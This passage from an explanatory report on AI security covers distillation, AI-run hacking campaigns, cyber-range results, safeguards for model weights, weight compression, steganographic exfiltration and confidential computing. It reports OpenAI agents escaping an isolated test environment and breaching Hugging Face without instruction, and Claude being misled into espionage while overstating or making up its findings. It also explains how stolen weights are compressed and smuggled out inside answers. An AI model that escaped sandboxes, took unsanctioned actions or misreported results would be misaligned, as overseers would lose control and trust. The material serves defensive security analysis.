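The agencies based their claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much the companies wanted the answers, but not how much their models improved. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. That is too little to replace the first and largest stage of training, in which a model absorbs general knowledge. It could matter a lot in the later stages, when developers use much smaller amounts of carefully chosen data to teach a model to reason and use tools.

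The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Paying for the answers would add little to that figure, since 10 billion tokens at an illustrative $10 per million cost $100,000. The criticism makes sense only if "true cost" means what the American companies spent developing the abilities, which a copier gets for almost nothing.

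Those making these claims stand to benefit from them. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that Chinese progress is not evidence against those limits because much of it comes from copying. Industry sources in China, who also have an interest in the answer, credit better algorithms and model designs. Smuggled chips may also have helped, since an American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on them.

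The speed of recent copying suggests that copying does help. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro both relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra, according to people cited by The Information in a report relayed by The Indian Express. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, and Moonshot followed shortly afterwards. If the report is right, Chinese companies can start using a new American model to improve their own about six weeks after its release.

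But copying can't fully explain the Chinese models' progress. Companies worldwide can buy answers from the same American models, and very few have built anything close to the best. The Chinese developers must also have good engineers, a lot of computing power and strong models of their own to train. Distillation probably helps them follow more closely and cheaply. The new defences may be a better test of how much it matters than any of the accusations. If they cut off most of the data and Chinese models keep improving at the same pace, distillation mattered less than Washington believes.

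### What locked-up weights would leave open

Even if a company protected its weights so well that no intelligence service could copy them, anyone who paid for enough of its models' answers could still train another model on those answers. An air gap can't prevent this for the copies that serve customers, and a limit on outbound data has to let the models' answers through.

Protecting the weights would still be worthwhile, because a state gains much less from distillation than from stealing them. With distillation, the state gets only an imitation, which may fail on questions it didn't think to cover. It also needs computers and engineers to train the imitation, and its requests pass through the company's own systems, where staff can look for them.

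A company can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by not selling access to it, as Anthropic largely did when it limited Mythos to about 40 companies. But then honest customers can't use the model, and the company loses most of the income that pays for the next one. Employees and partners can also still save the model's answers.

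## AI systems as attackers: the espionage campaign of 2025 and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

AI models can now break into some simulated company networks without human direction, for a few hundred dollars a time. When RAND wrote its scale of attackers in 2024, that took a team of skilled people. If criminals can now buy the skills of a state's hacking team, AI companies have more dangerous enemies than the scale suggests. So far, AI has made the technical work of hacking much cheaper, but there is little sign that it gives weak attackers a leading state's other advantages, such as staying hidden, planting agents or tapping communications networks.

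### A spying campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the hackers' accounts as it found them.

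People chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The attackers had persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences.

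If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Ten hackers could do the work of 50 to 100, roughly the difference in staff between OC3 and OC4 on RAND's scale. The real gain was probably smaller, because the hackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

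Anthropic's account warrants caution. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security firms could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic also could not see what the hackers did without Claude, so it may have overestimated Claude's share of the work. And it sells Claude as a tool for defenders, which gives it an interest in presenting AI as important to both attackers and defenders.

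GTG-1002 was already a state group, so even if every reported detail is right, the case is good evidence that AI saves strong attackers labour but weak evidence about how much it helps amateurs. Anthropic expects less experienced groups to follow, since the hackers relied mostly on free, standard tools.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

AI models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face without a human attacker. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around this isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

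Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software tools, took 17,600 actions in the attack. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the agents averaged at least four actions a minute. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

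Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Its staff concluded that the agent they traced "wasn't trying to break things" but was looking for answers to its test, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, a spy could deliberately direct the same skills at a company guarding secrets.

OpenAI was slow to realise what was happening. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

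OpenAI mistakenly thought it had isolated its test system. Companies also rely on isolation to keep their models' weights from being stolen, and an intruder who found a similar gap around the weights could send them out through it. The protections around the weights may well be stronger than those around a test system, but a company can't know this until it has seriously tried to break them, preferably with its own best models.

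Monitoring could also have helped. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards OpenAI already used in its products would have detected the incident. The company now plans stricter network controls and regular automated security tests for its research systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a similar failure, in which agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

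### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results in May, including the first completions of Cooling Tower, a range focused on systems that control physical equipment.

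| Range | Reported | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts |
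| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 full runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

The newest range, Zero Energy, has much stronger security, and its designers did not build in a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is the source of the run counts and also reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

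A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts, so 12 successes don't prove that a model always succeeds. But even 78 percent would be a very high success rate against a network that AISI had tried to secure.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could pay for almost six such runs, using the model's hacking skills instead of relying on his own limited ones.

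### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI responding to alerts. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. A real attacker would first have to gain that access, and then avoid anyone watching the network.

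Real networks can be easier to attack in other ways, since they have employees to fool and old, neglected software. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. But he also said the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

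Other experiments suggest that AI attacks succeed much less often against active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time against passive networks, but 0 to 55 percent of the time against networks defended by AI agents. In one simulated military network, the defending model contained the attack without losing any of the 15 computers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers varied a lot from run to run and left warning signs. Both experiments predate the Astra models, so newer attackers might do better.

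A more recent test suggests that stealth is improving much more slowly than other hacking skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51. Its attacks on fully hardened targets also failed. That seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, but "hardened" has no standard meaning, and a network where nobody responds to alerts lacks an important part of its defence.

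An AI attacker that is easy to detect is more useful to a criminal who needs only a few minutes with a customer database than to a spy who may need to go unnoticed for weeks while copying a model's weights.

### When weaker attackers get these tools

AISI tested the Astra models without their cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot turn off. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping hackers, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GTG-1002 showed how attackers can get around refusals by dividing an operation into tasks that look innocent. It is harder to do this for days without the AI company noticing, and Anthropic did eventually notice GTG-1002's operation.

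Models that anyone can download offer a simpler way around the safeguards. In July, AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays the same, models about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, will be free to download between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects this in 2027. The forecast could be too early. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models lagged by about seven months on whole simulated networks. Also, nobody had yet tested an open model on Zero Energy.

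A state could also steal the weights of a closed model and remove its refusals. It would then have an excellent tool for hacking its next target, so one theft could make others more likely.

Attackers are already using weaker tools. In November the European Commission confirmed an AI-generated campaign against its systems. EU security staff reportedly detected ARTEX in that campaign, a free program that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has also seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The Canadian government and Britain's welfare department also reported attacks that appeared to involve AI. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* cites a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and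 insurance firms, many of which reported 30 to 100 percent more breach activity than a year earlier.

These attacks have not required the skills of a leading state. The NCSC found that the weaknesses were not new and that the AI tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The Canadian and British governments had not identified the attackers by early December, and preliminary statements about which tools they used may prove wrong.

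AI has not yet turned amateurs into OC4 attackers, though in tests it has made some OC4 skills easier to obtain. Leading states may gain more than amateurs for now, because if they need fewer people for each OC4 operation, they can run many more. AI companies are among the likely targets.

### AI that finds the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several of them on a test copy of its research platform and fixed a number of real problems. One was a previously undiscovered mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, much as Storm-0558 did with its stolen Microsoft key.

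The British government is also trying out frontier models for defence (UK government, *When AI Leaves the Lab*). Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that models were finding flaws in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

These results are encouraging but limited. A count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain, and an attacker may need only one. Nobody has yet published a good comparison of similar organisations with and without such tools to show how many real break-ins the tools prevent.

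### Which side gains sooner

The main reason to think attackers will gain first is that they can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders still have to test each repair and install it without breaking anything. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* also says attackers will gain first, though defence may benefit more later. But who gains depends on what the attacker is trying to get past.

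Defenders have the best chance with new code, because they can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. An attacker who later uses an equally good model will tend to find few flaws that the defender hasn't already fixed. An AI company can also use its newest model months before outsiders get anything comparable. It should repeat the search with each new model, because a better one may find flaws that the last one missed. It also needs to act quickly, and the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

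Old systems favour the attacker, because finding a flaw doesn't help a defender who can't repair it. Witts quotes Chichester as saying, "We can't patch everything." An organisation can disconnect such a system or restrict what it can reach, but first it has to know the system exists. AI companies are young and have fewer old machines than a ministry, but they still buy start-ups and depend on suppliers. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through a forgotten test account. AI could also help defenders by searching for forgotten accounts and servers.

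Attacks that deceive people are the hardest to prevent with software. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, two of which were phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. AI makes it easy to write convincing messages in any language. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, prevent a fake website from collecting a login that works elsewhere, but they can't stop a researcher from explaining a training method to somebody he believes is a colleague. AI filters may catch some of these messages, but a company should assume that a few will succeed and limit how much any one employee can give away.

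## Anthropic's protections of 2025 and the idea of limiting outbound data

In May 2025 Anthropic published a fairly detailed account of how it guards its model weights. Careful companies already used most of the measures, but one measure relies on the large size of the weights. It limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A strict limit can stretch a theft from hours to weeks, which gives the company time to notice. Thieves can shorten that time by compressing the weights, and a strict limit is hard to maintain on computers that answer millions of customers.

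### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic grades its protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a different scale from RAND's. A model needs ASL-3 protections if, among other things, it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had this ability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main changes from a set of more than 100 new security controls.

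An employee who wants access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A hacker who has taken over one employee's account would also have to deceive or compromise somebody else. The permission expires after a limited time.

Anthropic's computers run only approved programs, a practice called allowlisting. The company claims only that this, together with monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Allowlisting may do little against an attack like the one on Axios, whose first stage ran inside a programming tool that developers' computers have to allow. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature, and Claude helps with the routine reviews.

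Anthropic described its outbound data limits as preliminary and experimental, and did not publish their values. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough yet. Anthropic said that even a loose limit had been useful, because setting it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems.

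The report discloses other gaps. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design, and Anthropic was still reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. In 2026, when it rewrote the policy behind the standard, Anthropic said that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards ever since.

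### Which attackers the standard covers

The policy requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but the requirement does not cover the attackers who matter most for state espionage.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Activists, criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days |
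| State programmes that attack broadly, without new methods | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

Anthropic calls employees with such access "sophisticated insiders", whatever their skill. An engineer who maintains the machines that run Claude would probably count as one even if he stole files as crudely as Linwei Ding did at Google. RAND puts insiders in OC3, so the standard requires less than SL3 on this point. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the standard would stop the targeted state operations that RAND grades OC4 and above.

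Anthropic added the exclusion of these employees on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) lists the change as a minor revision. Critics objected that the new exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff, since the policy does not define "systems that process model weights". They also suspected that the company had weakened the standard because it could not meet the original one. There is no public proof of that, and outsiders had no way to check.

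Anthropic defended the change by citing the harms that ASL-3 is meant to prevent. One was large numbers of amateurs getting help with weapons, which is more likely to happen if somebody finds a reliable way around the model's refusals than if an employee steals the model. The other was harm from models that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job, and here the company mainly feared sabotage by the models themselves. The argument about amateurs is reasonable, although a thief could pass a stolen model on to them. The argument about research is weaker, because a model that can do a researcher's job would be very useful to a rival developer or state.

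Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised Anthropic for a different change, dropping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and another officer must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting a trust that Anthropic created as an independent check. This makes hasty changes harder, but people outside the company still can't veto a change.

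Another dispute concerned the cloud companies that run Claude in their data centres. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order staff to take the weights from machines in the company's buildings. ASL-3 covers attacks by corporate spies, so Habryka thought Anthropic was breaking its policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all the cloud environments it used. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said the case was out of scope because he counted people with authorised access at those companies as insiders. He also doubted that the companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

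Habryka guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. His reading of "insider" seems closer to ordinary usage, and Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording. However the word is defined, the security of Anthropic's weights is limited by the security of the buildings they are in.

### Why a limit works

Most data that legitimately leaves the machines storing the weights, such as text, logs and test results, is tiny compared with the weights. A company can therefore limit the outbound transfer rate enough to make stealing the weights far too slow, while leaving enough capacity for legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) illustrates the principle with an example in which only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre. Nobody can then have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used.

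Most defences stop a particular kind of attack, which the company has to anticipate. An outbound limit still works against an intruder who uses an unknown flaw or a stolen password, as long as the intruder can't switch it off. RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit from SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), includes a physical limit around the enclosed networks that hold the weights.

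A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it out. Compressing it sixteenfold first, to 125 gigabytes, would cut that to about 35 hours.

The extra days give the defenders more chances to catch the thief. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 5 percent chance of noticing him each day. His chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of the number of days, which is about 30 percent for the full file and 93 percent for the compressed one. To restore the original 23 days, the company would have to cut its limit to about 63 kilobytes a second. Even that might not be enough, since Midnight Blizzard was in Microsoft's systems for about seven weeks before anyone noticed.

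### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies often compress their models two to four times to run them more cheaply, but they can't go much further without making the models worse or slower. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later on his own computers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much he could gain from this. Their method has four steps:

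1. Divide the weights in each layer into small groups of numbers.
2. Make a short list of typical groups, and replace each real group with a reference to the most similar one on the list.
3. Compress the remaining errors in the same way, for one to four rounds.
4. After the theft, rebuild approximate weights from the lists and train the model a little more to repair the damage.

The researchers tried this on two small models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with AQLM, a leading method of compressing models for normal use. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where random guessing gets about 25. The compression factors are relative to an original size of 16 bits per parameter.

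| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Score with the thief's method | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 60.3 |
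| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 34.0 |

Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The best support for the lower figure is the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points on the exam when compressed about 14 times. But the exam understates the damage. Compression raised the model's error in predicting ordinary web text (measured as log loss) from 3.28 to 3.69, so the compressed model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

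The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points when compressed by a factor of 11. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used 50 million tokens of training to repair it, but a billion to repair the smaller model. A state could easily afford more training, since a billion tokens is only about 0.01 percent of what Alibaba used to train the original.

The evidence for 100 times is weaker still. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, by a factor of 160 and found that the resulting numbers were very close to the originals, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would put companies with the largest models at greater risk, but those signs are not reliable until someone has tested a working model of that size. A company setting a limit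 should still assume at least sixteenfold compression, because a limit that is too high could let an attacker steal the model.

### Three ways to make stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights. One makes them harder to compress. Compression works by finding patterns, so the researchers trained a small model further while penalising similarities between the rows of numbers in each layer. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. In the illustration above, a file 10 percent larger would delay the thief by three and a half hours.

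A cleverer idea is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Some parts of a model work in pairs, so a company can alter one half of a pair and make the opposite change to the other. If it did this regularly, pieces that a thief stole on different days would not fit together. But the researchers showed that a thief can use standard mathematics to bring the pieces closer to a common form. They then restored a single layer with a few dozen steps of training. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

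The researchers thought the most promising defence was a watermark, a hidden mark that records where and when the company stored a particular copy. They spread a 128-bit message across one layer's weights, which took a tenth of a second. The message was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. If a stolen model turned up, the company could use the watermark to find out which data centre had leaked it.

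A watermark can't prevent the theft, though, and it is useless unless the company obtains the stolen weights, which an intelligence service running its copy in secret will never provide. The researchers did not test whether a thief could remove the mark, and they report no test of whether it survives the severe compression they describe. A watermark would be more useful against a criminal who sells the model or an employee who posts it online.

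### When customers need more data than the thief

An outbound limit is much less effective on machines that serve the public. For example, a service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at 4 bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes, twice the size of the trillion-parameter model described earlier. A limit high enough to let all the answers through would also let the weights through in half a day.

The company can at least check that everything leaving these machines looks like an answer to a customer. An intruder who controls a server would then have to hide the weights inside the answers, a technique called steganography. For example, where two words fit equally well, the intruder could make the server use "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The intruder would collect the answers through ordinary accounts and decode them.

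Brown and colleagues' formula for how long this would take divides the size of the compressed weights by the amount of hidden data the thief receives each day. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 accounts under the thief's control, and hidden data in up to a tenth of the output. The table uses those upper limits, and its times are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

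| What each account receives in a day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Text takes up much less data than video, so stolen data is harder to hide in it. A company can therefore reduce the risk by putting the software that makes images, speech and video on separate machines. The machines with the language model's weights then need to send out only text, so the limit on their outbound data can be much lower. The image and video models would still be exposed, but they may be less valuable.

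The number of accounts also makes a large difference. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation used about 24,000 accounts between them. With that many, the 188 days would become more than four years. An intelligence service might not need accounts of its own if it could intercept and decrypt other customers' answers.

Companies can also compress answers before sending them out, which allows a tighter limit on outbound data. Text compresses very well and model weights are generally harder to compress, so the tighter limit tends to hinder a thief more than customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes going much further with the most capable models. A weaker model would write the customer's full answer and send short questions to the stronger model while writing. Only the replies to those questions would leave the protected machines.

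Suppose the weaker model sent the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions for each of a billion requests a day. The replies would total 1.25 gigabytes a day, so a thief who controlled all of them would still need 100 days to send out 125 gigabytes. Customers would also get worse answers, because ten yes-or-no replies can't convey all the information the stronger model could provide, and long programs or subtle arguments might be much worse.

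### Checking answers for hidden data

A company can't reliably find data hidden in a model's answers just by reading them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) cites a 2023 method for perfectly secure steganography, which hides a message without changing the statistics of the text. Each answer then looks exactly like one that an uncompromised server might have given.

The alternative is to repeat the server's work on a second computer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose one. If the company fixes those random numbers in advance, it can process the same request on a second computer with the same weights and check whether the answer is the same. If a server picked "large" to send a 1, that word would often differ from the one its random number required.

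Even uncompromised computers don't always produce the same output, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and a tiny difference can change the choice between two nearly equally likely tokens. The checker has to tolerate these mismatches, so a thief can hide some data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this kind of check to put an upper bound on how much data a compromised server could hide. The bound matters more than catching every altered answer, because the company can use it to calculate the minimum time a theft would take.

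If a thief controls 0.2 percent of the users of the earlier service, which sends out 4 terabytes a day, and hidden data makes up a tenth of what they receive, he gets 0.8 gigabytes a day. He needs about 156 days for the 125-gigabyte file. If checking cut the hidden share to one part in a thousand (an invented figure), he would need about 43 years.

The company would only have to repeat a sample of answers, because the thief needs so many. If each answer has 1,000 tokens and carries 400 hidden bytes, stealing the same file requires more than 300 million altered answers. Repeating one in 10,000 answers at random would cover about 31,000 of the altered ones. A theft on this scale takes days or weeks, so the security team would have time to intervene after the first clear signs.

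The harder problem is deciding when the signs are clear. If a company ran a test every hour that wrongly flags an honest server 1 percent of the time, it would get a false alarm about every four days, and staff would soon start ignoring the alarms. Anytime-valid methods are statistical tests for continuous monitoring. They keep a running score, like the money of a gambler who keeps betting that the server is cheating. If the server is honest, the bets are no better than fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 percent chance of ever multiplying his money a hundredfold, however long he plays. The company can check the score whenever it likes and raise the alarm if it reaches that point.

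These checks work only if the intruder doesn't also control the second computer. It holds another copy of the weights, so the company has to protect it at least as carefully as the first. That should be easier, since it serves no customers and needs to send out little more than an alarm. Checking the words also won't reveal data hidden elsewhere, such as in tiny delays between parts of an answer. The company can block much of this leakage by sending answers at fixed intervals, though every customer would wait a little longer.

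## Confidential computing and encryption: keeping a model secret while it runs

Encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside hardware that even the machine's operator can't inspect. On Nvidia's recent chips, it slows a well-configured system by only a few percent.

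Confidential computing is a good defence against hackers who have taken over a server's software, but a poor one against a state that can get somebody into the data centre. In 2025, researchers who could open a server defeated the protection with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### Why a running model is exposed

A model answers a request by turning it into numbers and multiplying them by the model's weights, billions of times for each token. Ordinary encryption makes the weights look like random data, and multiplying by the encrypted weights gives a useless answer, so the chip needs them in readable form. A popular model runs day and night in many data centres, so readable copies of its weights exist all the time.

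Several parties may be able to read a model's weights from a server's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the operating system, the hypervisor (software that lets several customers share a machine), another customer on the same machine, and people with physical access. An intruder who controls the hypervisor doesn't need the key to the encrypted weights, because he can wait for the machine to decrypt them. The dispute over whether Anthropic's cloud providers could take its weights concerned the same weakness.

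### How a protected chip handles a request

Confidential computing sets up a closed area in the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. A server with Nvidia GPUs needs two of them. A processor from Intel or AMD protects a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and the GPU protects its own memory. Nvidia has published few details of its part, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, driver code and experiments on an H100, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. A request to a protected model goes roughly like this:

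1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU. Nobody can change the key later, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the server starts, the GPU checks that its internal software carries Nvidia's signature. It also records a hash of each part, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software.
3. The GPU and the protected virtual machine agree on secret keys for the messages between them.
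4. The GPU produces a signed report of its fingerprints. A checking program confirms that the signature comes from a genuine Nvidia chip and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The processor produces a similar report about the virtual machine. This step is attestation.
5. If both reports pass, the AI company's key server releases the key to the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the hardware decrypts them only in protected memory.
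6. The customer's request also arrives encrypted. The virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for the trip to the GPU, which works out the answer and returns it the same way.

If an intruder changes the program that runs the model so that it also saves the weights to a disk he can read, the program's fingerprint changes and the key server won't release the key. But attestation only identifies the software and can't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker extract the weights, both attestation reports will still pass.

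The weights are readable inside the GPU, where a firewall keeps the rest of the server out. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read the GPU's control registers from outside. These registers hold the GPU's settings and status. Turning the protection on cut the share of addresses that returned a value from about 8 percent to 0.02 percent. That still left 1,042 readable addresses, and Nvidia has not publicly explained most of them. The researchers also found that some information about commands travelled unencrypted, and that timing could reveal the size of some transfers. These leaks concern activity around the model rather than the weights themselves. However, the researchers could not check every route for leaks, because part of Nvidia's software is closed source.

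Apple uses the same idea mainly to keep its customers' data from Apple itself. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and the phone sends them only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. An AI company also wants to keep its weights from the cloud provider, intruders and most of its own staff.

According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI has called for extending confidential computing to AI chips, Anthropic has co-written a paper on designing systems that use it, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into everyday use. Several practical problems remain, including how to investigate a break-in on a machine whose memory the company's own security team can't inspect.

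### What the protection costs

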